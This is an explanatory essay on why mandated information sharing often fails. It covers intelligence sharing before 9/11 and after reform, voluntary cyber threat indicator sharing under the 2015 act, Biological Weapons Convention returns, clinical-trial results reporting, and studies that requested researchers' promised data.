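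The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006) reconstructs what happened next, using invented first names for most of those involved. Al-Mihdhar reached Kuala Lumpur on January 5, 2000. By then the CIA had a photocopy of his Saudi passport, which contained a visa for multiple entries to the United States, and knew that his visa application gave New York as his destination. "Dwight", an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit, read this and at about 9:30 that morning began a message to tell FBI headquarters and the New York office. He needed the go-ahead of the unit's deputy chief to send it, CBS News reported. At about four in the afternoon, a CIA desk officer, "Michelle", added a note to the draft: "pls hold off on CIR for now", on the deputy chief's instructions. (A CIR was the CIA's standard form of message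 to another agency.)

About three hours later, Michelle sent a cable to CIA stations abroad saying that someone had passed al-Mihdhar's travel documents to the FBI. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found no document or witness to confirm this. Michelle told investigators that she must have heard it from someone else. Anyone at the CIA who read her cable would have thought that the FBI already had the documents.

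In mid-January, Dwight emailed the deputy chief to ask whether the message was "a no go" or whether he should rewrite it. Investigators found no reply. A month later, he asked a computer contractor to delete some old drafts but keep the message, which was never sent.

The FBI heard about the Malaysian meeting. Its daily threat update for January 5 repeated a CIA cable almost word for word, including a misspelt place name, and a CIA officer briefed an FBI supervisor that night. The officer then emailed colleagues exactly what he had said, in case the FBI later complained that it had not been told everything. Neither the update nor the email mentioned the visa, the most important detail for an agency responsible for domestic threats.

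On January 15, 2000, the future 9/11 hijackers Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar flew from Bangkok to Los Angeles. In March, CIA field stations reported that al-Hazmi had made the trip. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found no evidence that anyone had shared this with the FBI. Between January and March, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the men's travel, and some had several chances over the following 18 months to recognize the cables' significance. None of them put either man on the State Department's watchlist, although the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had reminded every field office in December 1999 of its duty to list suspected terrorists. Nor did anyone at the Center check that the FBI had received al-Mihdhar's passport information, although some officers said such checks should have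 been routine.

The next opportunity came on June 11, 2001, in New York, when an FBI analyst met FBI agents who were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen the previous October. She showed them three photographs from Kuala Lumpur and asked if they recognised a suspect. The agents asked who the men were and why someone had followed them. The analyst had found NSA reports that would have helped to answer, but they carried the warning against sharing with criminal investigators. She had not asked for permission to share them, and told the agents she could not say more because of "the wall". A CIA analyst who was also there knew much more about the Kuala Lumpur meeting but kept quiet because, he later said, he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst assumed he would have spoken up if he had known anything.

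Al-Mihdhar had left the United States, but he returned on July 4. On August 22, the FBI analyst and a colleague learned that he had entered the country, and two days later he and al-Hazmi were on the watchlist. On August 28, the analyst asked the New York office to find al-Mihdhar. Her request reached one of the *Cole* agents, who wanted to join the search. She told him that the wall barred him from taking part and that he should destroy his copy of the request. She already had permission to share the NSA material with criminal agents, but she did not tell him. He replied angrily, and correctly, that the wall applied only to information from surveillance under the 1978 act. The FBI did not find either man before the attacks.

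The same misunderstanding affected another case that month. FBI agents in Minneapolis suspected that Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student, meant to hijack an aircraft. To talk to the local federal prosecutor, they needed permission from the Criminal Division, which they were free to contact. They believed they needed the gatekeeper's permission instead. Headquarters did not correct them or ask anyone. After headquarters dropped the idea of an intelligence warrant, the agents could legally have sought a criminal one, but nobody thought of it.

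### How far the inquiries can be trusted

Grewe concluded that in the summer of 2001 there was "no legal reason why the information could not have been shared". The Federation of American Scientists quoted this passage when the government declassified her monograph in 2009. None of the information on the two men came from an FBI intelligence investigation or from surveillance under the 1978 act, so neither the 1995 procedures nor the court's orders applied. The NSA's reports carried a warning that sharing them required permission, which the analyst got when she finally asked. The CIA's reports carried no such warning.

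There was some reason to doubt Grewe's neutrality, because she was rebutting Attorney General John Ashcroft. He had blamed the 1995 procedures and a related memorandum by Jamie Gorelick, then deputy attorney general, who by 2004 was one of the Commission's ten members. But separate reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001, all before the attacks, had found that officials were ignoring the intent of the procedures. Grewe's legal reading of the summer's events also follows from the wording of the procedures, which anyone can check.

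Grewe's conclusion still somewhat understates the fault in the rules themselves. If agents, analysts, headquarters lawyers and the FBI's deputy director all misread them for six years, the rules were probably bad, as the Law Commission argued about data-sharing law in Britain. Another Justice Department review had called the 1995 procedures vague in 1999 and recommended rewriting them. Grewe notes that their drafters had ordinary espionage in mind, where investigators identify the spy before prosecutors bring charges. But bin Laden kept planning attacks after prosecutors indicted him in 1998, so investigators and prosecutors had to work at the same time.

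Investigators had much less success establishing motives. Everyone who had handled Dwight's draft in January 2000, including Dwight, told them they remembered nothing about it. The CIA's inspector general says the draft apparently went unsent because it was in the wrong format or needed editing, while the Justice Department's found the note ordering a delay, but no evidence of why the deputy chief wanted one or that he had opened the draft. He could have been guarding his agency's territory, protecting a source, or asking for edits that everyone then forgot about.

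Simple rivalry is a poor explanation in one respect, because three FBI employees working inside the bin Laden unit opened the draft within two days. One of them described his job as the "eyes and ears" of the FBI's New York office, which investigated the *Cole* bombing later that year. If the CIA was hiding the visa from the FBI, it had still given FBI employees access to the information. The three may have felt bound by the CIA's clearance rules or assumed that the message would go out as usual.

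Agencies also contest what inquiries find. In the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report*, officials said that nearly every charge they had managed to check had serious problems and that the inspector general had quoted emails and cables selectively. They also complained that they had ten days to answer a report that had taken years. The Washington Times (2007) reported that two successive CIA directors rejected the inspector general's call for a board to judge individual responsibility. As a result, nobody tested these competing accounts in a formal hearing.

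The larger weakness is in how governments choose what to investigate. An inquiry into one attack can show in detail how an exchange failed, but not how common such failures were. The Defense Department's inspector general could sample fingerprint cases and estimate how often the services had failed to send the cards, but no one has counted how many messages the CIA's bin Laden unit drafted for the FBI in 2000, how many it sent, or how many of those it held back were worthless. Investigators who knew the hijackers' names could pick out six cables and ask why the people who read them had missed their significance. Those people had seen the six among thousands, when the government was expecting attacks in several countries.

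### The Commission's diagnosis

*How to Do It* (2004), another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, put much of the blame on incentives. An official who shared too much risked criminal, civil or disciplinary penalties and could expect little reward, while "there are no punishments for not sharing information". Sales later built his argument about careers on the same imbalance. The chapter also criticised the rule that a recipient must show a "need to know", which works only if someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. When the NSA wrote its reports in January 2000, nobody could have known that investigators of a bombing nine months later would want them.

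They proposed that agencies write each report with its content separate from its source. Most of the content could then circulate widely on a network that users could search across agencies, and users could apply for access to more detail. The system would record who had looked at what.

The commissioners did not think this alone would have been enough. They counted poor information sharing among the "symptoms, not the disease", because no one had been in charge of the al-Mihdhar case, with the power to draw information from every agency, assign tasks and check that people had done them. The evidence supports them. One reader with clear responsibility for the case might have done more than the sixty who had none, since each of them could reasonably suppose that another had told the FBI. The CIA's inspector general likewise called the watchlisting failure a "systemic breakdown" and attributed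 it to overwork, unclear responsibilities and poor management. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General attributed the FBI's part in the failure to both individuals and the Bureau's system.

A rule that only punished withholding would therefore have left much of the problem unsolved. It could have encouraged the CIA analyst to speak in June 2001, but it would have had little effect on people who thought the information had already been sent or who never noticed that it mattered.

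### Three laws and a small office

Congress first removed legal barriers. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 replaced the "primary purpose" test with a requirement that intelligence be a "significant purpose" of the surveillance. It also allowed prosecutors to share intelligence from grand jury hearings and wiretaps, and required the Attorney General to pass foreign intelligence found in criminal cases to the CIA's director. Agents had also exaggerated the grand jury rule, which covered only what prosecutors had put before a grand jury. Some FBI offices interpreted it so broadly that it could cover most of an investigation.

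The Homeland Security Act of 2002 required the President to set procedures for sharing threat information among federal agencies and with state and local officials. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the Information Sharing Environment, which it defined as "an approach that facilitates the sharing of terrorism information". That definition names no item, deadline or recipient. In 2004 and again in 2005, the President ordered agencies to share terrorism information, much as Justice Department officials had once considered repeating their instructions to the FBI.

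PM-ISE, the office that ran the scheme, opened in April 2005, initially for two years. Its own account, *A Brief History of the Information Sharing Environment (ISE)*, describes its authority as "government-wide" and the scheme as a success. It also shows how little the office controlled. The Director of National Intelligence administered its staff and money, each agency kept its own data, and the departments led the projects that made up the Environment. In 2007, Congress asked the office whether access to data could depend on the user's mission instead of the existing access rules. The office answered that this was not feasible, though it would have come close to what the Commission wanted.

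PM-ISE's more visible successes were in standardisation. Federal agencies had been using more than a hundred different markings for information that was sensitive but not classified, so recipients often could not tell what each one allowed. The office negotiated a single system to replace them. It also helped create a common format for police reports of suspicious activity, which local forces could share without sending everything to a central database. Both changes made data easier to pass on in usable form without requiring agencies to give up anything they valued, which may be why an office with few powers could achieve them.

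The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put terrorism information sharing on its list of high-risk government activities in 2005. Three years later, it reported that the government had not defined what results the Information Sharing Environment was supposed to produce, so nobody could measure progress. The GAO removed the subject from the list in February 2017, after finding that the government had met its five criteria: committed leadership, enough capacity, a plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. The first four concern management, so a programme could meet them and still deliver information that nobody uses.

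Inspectors general who looked at the same work in the field were less satisfied. In March 2017, the inspectors general of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security jointly reported that agencies were committed to sharing counterterrorism information but had overlapping roles and coordinated poorly in places. Their report made 23 recommendations. In December 2024, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not asked its 56 field offices for intelligence before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and had later wrongly told Congress that it had. There was no barrier between FBI headquarters and its field offices, and headquarters could have obtained the information by asking for it.

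### When the data had already arrived

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner flying from Amsterdam to Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. The device caught fire and passengers overpowered him. Five weeks earlier, his father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria that his son had fallen in with extremists and might be in Yemen. The embassy reported this to Washington, and the National Counterterrorism Center entered the name in its database. The government had set up the Center on the Commission's advice to bring all such intelligence together. The NSA had separately picked up signs that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack.

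The White House's review, published in January 2010, concluded that the people who needed the information, including analysts at the Center, had been able to get it but had failed to connect it. News of al-Mihdhar's visa had not reached the FBI until late August 2001, whereas the embassy's warning about Abdulmutallab reached the right institution within days. He still boarded the aircraft with a valid US visa. A misspelling of his name had led the State Department to believe at first that he had no visa.

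The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence listed 14 points of failure in May 2010. Several were failures to share information. The CIA did not distribute some key reporting until after the attack, and some FBI analysts could not open relevant reports because of how their computer accounts were set up. But most of the failures involved people who had the information or could have found it. CIA officers searched too narrowly, the Center's watchlisting staff did no further research on the name, and analysts were thinking mainly about attacks inside Yemen.

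The committee's list suggests that information sharing still failed after eight years of reform, but mainly at a different point. Before 2001, information often went unshared because someone thought it could not be sent. In 2009, more of it reached its recipients but went unused among a great deal of other material. This comparison rests on two cases, both chosen because an attacker got through, and the second attack failed only because the bomb malfunctioned.

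### Posner's dissent and the cost of wide access

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, reviewed the 9/11 Commission's report for the *New York Times* in August 2004 and argued that its narrative did not support its proposals. He thought the attacks had succeeded mainly because surprise attacks are hard to prevent, and that a government finds it especially hard to prepare for something that has never happened before. He accepted that agencies hoard information because it gives them power. But he also thought that no network could make sense of the volume of intelligence, and that fear of spies like Aldrich Ames was a proper reason to limit who saw it. He argued that centralising intelligence would slow it down and reduce the range of views that reached the President.

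Wider sharing can make relevant reports harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts receive a million reports a year, of which 100 concern a real plot. Even if they correctly flag 99% of those and wrongly flag only 1% of the rest, they will flag 99 relevant reports and 9,999 irrelevant ones, so only about one flagged report in a hundred is worth acting on. If wider sharing then doubles the number of irrelevant reports and adds no relevant ones, that share falls to about one in two hundred. More sharing helps only if it brings in enough relevant reports to make up for the extra irrelevant ones, or if the new reports help analysts judge the old ones.

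Posner's argument explains December 2009 well but January 2000 less well. In the earlier case, CIA officers had already found al-Mihdhar's visa among all their data, and an FBI agent on loan to them had written the message, which then sat unsent in a computer for 20 months. Posner is right to be cautious about whether sending it would have prevented the attacks. The CIA's inspector general said only that earlier watchlisting could have kept al-Mihdhar out of the country in July 2001, and that telling the FBI might have led to surveillance of both men, which could have revealed their flight training.

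Posner's concern about security proved sound in 2010. After 2001, the State Department had made many of its diplomatic cables available on a secret military network so that soldiers and analysts elsewhere could use them. Chelsea Manning, an Army private in Iraq with ordinary access to the network, copied about 250,000 of them without anyone noticing and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them with several newspapers. The Commission had wanted wide access together with controls and a record of every search, but the government had provided the access before it had adequate controls.

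According to PM-ISE's history, national security leaders reacted by improving safeguards and did not slow sharing. President Obama created a steering committee and a task force on insider threats, and gave PM-ISE a new office for protecting classified information. The State Department, however, had suffered diplomatic damage from a security failure on another department's network, and it disconnected its cable database from that network. This also cut off the soldiers and analysts for whom it had supplied the cables.

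## Usage records of sharing programmes

The inquiries into the September 2001 attacks traced a handful of messages but could not establish how often such messages failed to get through. Programmes that record what their members send make a rough estimate possible. US companies can choose whether to send the government technical data about cyberattacks. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, have promised to send one another annual reports on their laboratories and related matters. US law goes further with clinical trials and requires the sponsors of many of them to post results on a public register.

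### Cyber threat indicators

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with the government or other companies, but does not require them to. These indicators include the internet address of an attacking computer or the sender of a phishing email. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. In return, the act limits the company's liability for sharing, exempts the data from public records requests, gives some protection from antitrust law and restricts regulators' use of what they receive, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

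The main channel is a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs within the Department of Homeland Security. Members connect their computers to it and receive indicators in real time. Federal agencies were under more pressure to join than companies were. In October 2015, the White House budget office gave them 12 months to set up automated sharing with the department, and in January 2016 the White House told them in a memorandum to take part actively.

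The department's inspector general has audited the service every two years. The counts below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), except the 2016 volume, which comes from DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). From 2017, the volumes include defensive measures, such as ways of blocking an attack.

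| Year | Federal members | Other members | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 0.2 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The act was in force throughout these years, so its protections can't explain why the volume fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022 and then recovered. Two senders account for most of both changes. A federal body that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part in 2022. In March 2024, a cybersecurity platform joined and began passing on data from its customers. That year, it supplied 89% of the collection open to all members and 83% of the one reserved for federal agencies.

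Those percentages equal about 4.4 million indicators in each collection. The two contributions are so close in size that they are probably the same indicators counted twice. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, roughly 40% more than in 2023 instead of nearly ten times as much.

Some of the older totals also count indicators twice. For 2018, DHS OIG had reported 4 million indicators sent to federal bodies and 407,831 sent to private ones, and noted that the first figure already included the second. The later series gives a 2018 total of 4,407,831, the sum of the two. The auditors tried to verify the jump in 2020 and could not. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) describes an agency whose staff could not query their own databases without a contractor, because the agency had shut down the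 reporting dashboard in 2018 for lack of staff.

Very few members sent anything in the early years, with only 2 of 188 doing so in 2017 and 9 of 252 in 2018. A member gets the feed whether or not it contributes, so this looks like the free riding in Gordon and colleagues' model. But the auditors' interviews also point to more ordinary obstacles. Smaller agencies and companies could write up a threat in an email but didn't have the staff or software to convert it into the format the service accepts. Some federal bodies were willing to share with American companies but not with the foreign members who could also see the data. Others told CISA they had nothing new to offer.

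CISA put little effort into the service. In 2017 and 2018 it had no dedicated staff for it, and the manager's share of time on the programme dropped from 50% to 20%. DHS OIG blamed inadequate outreach for the small membership in 2024. Inadequate outreach may explain why few new members joined, but it does not explain well why the service lost half its members in a single year, between 2020 and 2021. The auditors heard mainly from members who stayed, rather than from those who could have said why they left. They asked 135 participants for their views on the service and got 10 replies, all from private bodies.

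Other official reviewers were more positive. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) credited the act with contributing to the exchange of threat information, and noted that non-federal bodies previously had no readily available way to share it. In IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), inspectors general from seven parts of the government found that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. Both reviews covered more than the automated service, since agencies also exchange threat data by email, in written reports and face to face. However, many of their tests checked procedure, such as whether agencies had issued guidelines and classified data correctly, and an agency can pass those tests while sending very little data.

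### A safe harbour with an expiry date

Congress wrote the act to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. The law that ended a federal government shutdown revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It lapsed again for a few days. On February 3, President Trump signed an extension to September 30, 2026, retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A stopgap funding law later extended the act to December 11, 2026.

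The act was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but it was due to expire within days. Congressional negotiators were discussing another stopgap that would last into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). They had not agreed on it, and it would keep the act in force only if it included an extension of the act, as the previous stopgap had.

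Few people in Congress seem to oppose the act itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on free speech. The House put an extension to 2035 into its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reported that a Senate motion to begin debate on the bill failed in July, when the 50–46 vote in favour fell short of the 60 votes needed, and that the Democrats who voted against it cited military action involving Iran and the size of the defence budget.

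The first lapse could have shown how much the protections matter, since companies went six weeks without them. CISA officials had told auditors beforehand that the volume of indicators would probably fall if the act expired. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the effect on actual sharing "appears to have been limited", but gave no counts. Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because companies had reason to expect a renewal and lawyers may need longer than six weeks to close a working channel.

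Industry groups say that repeated short extensions are themselves harmful. In a letter to House leaders, several associations argued that a lapse would undermine Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). These groups benefit from the law's protections and would be expected to say this, but their claim is plausible because a company has less reason to build a sharing system if the law behind it may expire in ten weeks.

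### Returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspectorate. In 1986, its members agreed to exchange information every year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The returns, known as confidence-building measures, are due on April 15 and use standard forms. Governments list high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

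This commitment is much more specific than the cyber act. It sets out the data, the form, the date and the recipient, which is a small support unit at the United Nations in Geneva that passes the returns on to the other members. But the commitment is political, since it comes from decisions of the members' review conferences and not from the treaty's text, and there is no penalty for breaking it.

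For more than three decades, fewer than half of the members sent a return in a typical year. The share passed half only in the early 2020s, when the convention had about 185 members. Each government decides whether to make its return public, and most returns have been open only to other members. The only consequences for a government that sends nothing are reminders and omission from the unit's published list of governments that sent a return.

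Many of the countries that submit no return have little to declare, so reluctance to reveal secrets is probably not the main reason for the gaps. To fill in the forms properly, an official has to collect answers from the health, agriculture and defence ministries, which is a lot of work for a small foreign ministry when few people may read the result. The support unit has no mandate to analyse or check the returns, and it circulates them in the language they arrive in.

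A state can also submit its return on time but give false information. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987 while running the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. Russia acknowledged an offensive programme in its 1992 return, after the Soviet Union collapsed. A count of submissions for the late 1980s would have included the Soviet Union among the states meeting their commitments.

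### Clinical-trial results

Doctors and patients need the results of both successful and unsuccessful trials, but sponsors have often left those of unsuccessful trials unpublished. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 therefore made reporting a legal duty for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage. The sponsor must post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome. Sponsors can get more time in some cases, for instance while they seek approval for a new product.

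DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial whose results were due under the regulations that took effect in January 2017. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (41%) had reported on time, 964 had reported late, and 1,523 had posted nothing. In total, 64% had reported. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

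Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and hospitals had, which is not what one would expect if commercial secrecy were the main obstacle. Sponsors with many trials also did much better than those with few. A large company usually has an office that files results routinely, whereas a university may leave the task to a researcher who does it once every few years and whose grant has run out. Routine may also explain why the Air Force's investigators did best with fingerprint cards.

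The Oxford group behind the study also ran a public tracker, which later showed results for roughly three-quarters of the trials that were due to report. This figure includes late reports, so it is comparable to the 64% from 2020, not the 41%. Reporting has improved, but slowly for a duty that dates from 2007.

The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, if a sponsor doesn't correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice. A sponsor that took another year to comply could owe more than $3.6 million for one trial. But the Food and Drug Administration didn't send its first formal notice until April 2021, and by the end of 2024 it had sent a handful and fined nobody. On this record, a sponsor's expected penalty was close to zero. Researchers have since tested whether a simple reminder works better.

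The government had excused sponsors from posting results for trials that ended before the 2017 regulations if the product was approved only later. In 2020, a federal court in New York ruled that the law did not allow this exemption, which had covered about a decade of trials.

### Why participation differed

| | Cyber indicators | Biological returns | Trial results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | None for companies, an instruction for federal agencies | Political promise, due every year | Legal duty, due within a year |
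| **Who can see that an item is missing** | Usually nobody | Other members, and the public in part | Anyone |
| **Penalty** | None | None | Up to $10,000 a day, with no fines by the end of 2024 |
| **Benefit to the sender** | Small, since members who send nothing get the same feed | Some diplomatic credit | Avoiding embarrassment and a possible fine |
| **Who sent** | 9 of 252 members in 2018 | Just over half of members by the early 2020s | 41% of trials on time, 64% in all (2020) |

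The last row mixes units. A cyber programme member that sent nothing may have had nothing to send, while every trial in the 2020 study had results due. The three programmes also differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate one cause.

Still, the cyber act reduced senders' legal risk the most, but its service had the smallest share of senders. Members had no safe harbour for sending biological returns and no penalty for withholding them, yet about half eventually sent them. The most likely reason is that a return is a specific document with a due date, so people notice when one is missing, which they usually do not with an indicator.

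Making overdue results visible does not always get them reported either. More than a third of the trials in the 2020 study had no results on the register. Anyone can look up a trial and see that its results are overdue, so people have some reason to treat silence as bad news. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals instead. Even so, funders, patients and others whose opinion matters to a university apparently did not look, or did not mind enough for the missing results to harm the university.

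### What a count of messages misses

Members of the cyber service complained mostly about the quality of the information they received. Of the 17 that DHS OIG consulted for its 2020 report, 11 said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do. An internet address with no explanation might belong to an active attacker, to one who abandoned it months ago or to an ordinary company. Some indicators on the public feed were harmless addresses that set off false alarms. Security teams then waste time investigating these alarms or block a legitimate service.

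Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking an indicator costs a recipient $20 and that a useful one saves it $1,000. A careful sender supplies 100 indicators, 50 of them useful, which saves the recipient $50,000 and costs it $2,000 to check. A careless sender supplies 10,000, of which 50 are also useful, so the saving is the same but checking costs $200,000. The careless sender has shared a hundred times as many indicators and left the recipient $150,000 worse off. Automatic filters make checking cheaper, but only if senders label their data well enough. CISA officials told auditors that volume bothered members less than the difficulty of picking out the indicators relevant to their own industry.

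Cost figures can mislead in the same way. The service costs about $1 million a month to run. If that held in earlier years, each indicator cost about $15 in 2022 and a little over $1 in 2024. A manager could present this drop as a great gain in efficiency, when most of it came from one company joining.

A falling count can reflect good judgement. CISA sent companies 13,163 classified indicators in 2020, 2,315 in 2023 and none in 2024. It stopped because it concluded that the successes did not justify the money and staff time. Annual totals also count a useful sample the same as a false alarm, although a single well-explained item can be more useful than many addresses sent without explanation. After the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in widely used software, CISA and military analysts used shared samples to trace where variants of the code came from.

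In 2017 the auditors criticised the department for emphasising speed and volume over quality. But their first recommendation in 2022 was that CISA verify how many indicators it had shared. CISA replied that it had introduced a score showing whether other sources supported an indicator. The auditors correctly ruled that this did not answer the recommendation, because it did not produce a reliable total, though the score was probably more useful to members than a total would have been.

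## Tests in which researchers ask for promised data

No one could tell from the records of the US cyber service whether a member that sent nothing had anything to send. Scientific papers mostly avoid that problem because many include a promise to share one known item, the data behind the paper's results. Asking for that data is probably the most direct way to test a written commitment. A researcher finds authors who have made the promise, asks each for the data, sends a reminder or two and, after a set time, counts the usable data sets that have arrived.

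### How much data arrived

Psychologists at the University of Amsterdam unintentionally ran such a test. In June 2005, they wanted to check whether a few extreme values had distorted recent findings, so they requested the data from 141 articles in four journals of the American Psychological Association. The researchers they contacted had all signed a form accepting the association's ethical principles, which include sharing data with colleagues who want to reanalyse it. Over six months, the team sent more than 400 emails and gave some researchers a detailed study plan, an ethics committee's approval, signed promises of confidentiality and full CVs. Wicherts, Borsboom and colleagues reported in *The poor availability of psychological research data for reanalysis* (2006) that about 27% of those contacted shared data, and that the team received 64 of 249 data sets.

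The Public Library of Science (PLOS), an open-access publisher, had a more explicit rule. Its authors had to agree, as a condition of publication, to make their data freely available on reasonable request. Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, asked ten authors of medical papers for their data. When four refused, Vickers wrote again, identifying himself as a PLOS editorial board member and reminding them of the rule, but none of the four sent the data. Only one of the ten authors shared data, within hours of settling which variables the team needed. With so few requests, the true rate of sharing could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

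Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021), in *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, examined 875 articles in *Nature* and *Science* from nine fields. They looked for the data behind the result most important to each paper's conclusion. When some or all of it was missing, they wrote to the authors, specified what they needed and sent up to two reminders. Within 60 days, they had obtained data for 39% of the 310 papers they asked about, with rates from 28% to 56% depending on the field.

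A much larger test produced a much lower figure. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined every article published in 333 BioMed Central journals in January 2019. In 1,792 of them, the authors had said they would share their data. When asked for it, only 254 replied and 123 (7%) provided data, according to the Meta-Research Center's *Promised Data Unavailable?* Part of the gap between this 7% and the smaller test's 39% may be due to the choice of journals, since *Nature* and *Science* have relatively strict data policies and publish prominent papers.

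More recent tests have found little improvement. For *Data is not available upon request*, Hussey (2025) chose a field small enough to pursue everyone in it, and requested the data from 52 articles, published between 2018 and 2022, that used a particular psychological test of people's automatic associations. He contacted at least two authors per article and, if they objected to making the data public, offered to keep it private and sign any agreement they wanted. Researchers agreed to share the data from 22 articles, but after 60 days Hussey had received data from only 14 of the 52 (27%). Eighteen of the articles included a promise to share data on request, and he received data from three of those.

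For *Data sharing statements*, a 2025 study of clinical research, investigators emailed 419 authors who had promised data on request. Only 43 (10%) said they were able or willing to share without setting conditions. These were only offers, and many of the offers Hussey received did not lead to any data being shared.

### Whether a promise made sharing more likely

People who had promised nothing might have shared even less, so a low rate does not by itself show that promises are useless. Two of the studies compare these groups. Tedersoo and colleagues obtained data from 42% of authors who had declared it available on request and 38% of those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Hussey's sample, 17% of authors who had promised data shared it, compared with 26% of those whose articles had no statement about data. That difference could also be due to chance, because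 only 18 authors had promised data.

These results fit the two-developer game, in which a promise that nobody checks has no effect. But most of the authors without a statement had still published in journals with a general rule on sharing, so the studies mainly measure what a written statement adds to such a rule.

Many authors also had little choice about making the statement. In Hussey's field, the proportion of articles with one rose from 0% in 2018 to 100% in 2022 as journals began to require it, while sharing showed no steady trend. An author who fills in a compulsory box may feel less bound by it than someone who volunteers a promise. The request studies therefore provide little evidence about promises made freely, which people might be more likely to keep.

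### Refusal, inability and silence

Some authors who sent no data had not refused to share it. The BMJ figures in the table come from *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?*, for which researchers wrote to 38 authors who had indicated that their data was available.

| Test | Sent data | Replied but sent nothing | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tedersoo and colleagues (310 papers) | 39% | 19% | 41% |
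| BMJ articles (38 authors) | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| Gabelica and colleagues (1,792 papers) | 7% | 7% | 86% |
| Hussey (52 articles) | 27% | 56% | 17% |

Tedersoo and colleagues suspect that most authors who never replied were declining by staying silent. Some may not have received the request. Two of the ten email addresses that Savage and Vickers tried no longer worked, and one of those authors was on maternity leave. Hussey persisted and got replies about 83% of the articles. He still obtained data for about the same proportion as the Amsterdam team had 20 years earlier, so reaching the silent authors would probably have produced more explanations than data.

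When Tedersoo and colleagues asked 65 authors why they had declined to share their data, 29% said they had no time to look for the data, 28% had lost it, and 23% cited privacy or the law. Another 11% gave no specific reason.

Researchers are most clearly unable to share data when they have lost it. Wicherts and Bakker (2012) report that a close colleague told one of them he would gladly send his data, but it was "seven computers ago". They also cite a survey of 192 Dutch research psychologists, two-thirds of whom said they did not archive their data. One author in Hussey's study had recently wiped a laptop that held the only data from several studies. Another, whom an article named as the person to contact for data, had never had it.

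Tedersoo and colleagues estimated that the data obtainable on request declined by about 5.9% a year. At that rate, half of what authors could supply at publication would be unavailable after about 12 years. Many of these authors made their promises honestly, but fulfilling them depended on keeping files in order through job changes, new computers and retirement.

Lack of time is harder to classify. One of the PLOS authors said he was too busy, and when Savage and Vickers offered to wait, he answered that it was too much work. At another institution, researchers said it would take too long to organise and label the data. In both cases, sharing was possible but would have taken a lot of work, because nobody had prepared the data for outsiders when the paper came out. To fulfil a request, a busy person then has to do days of work for a stranger's benefit.

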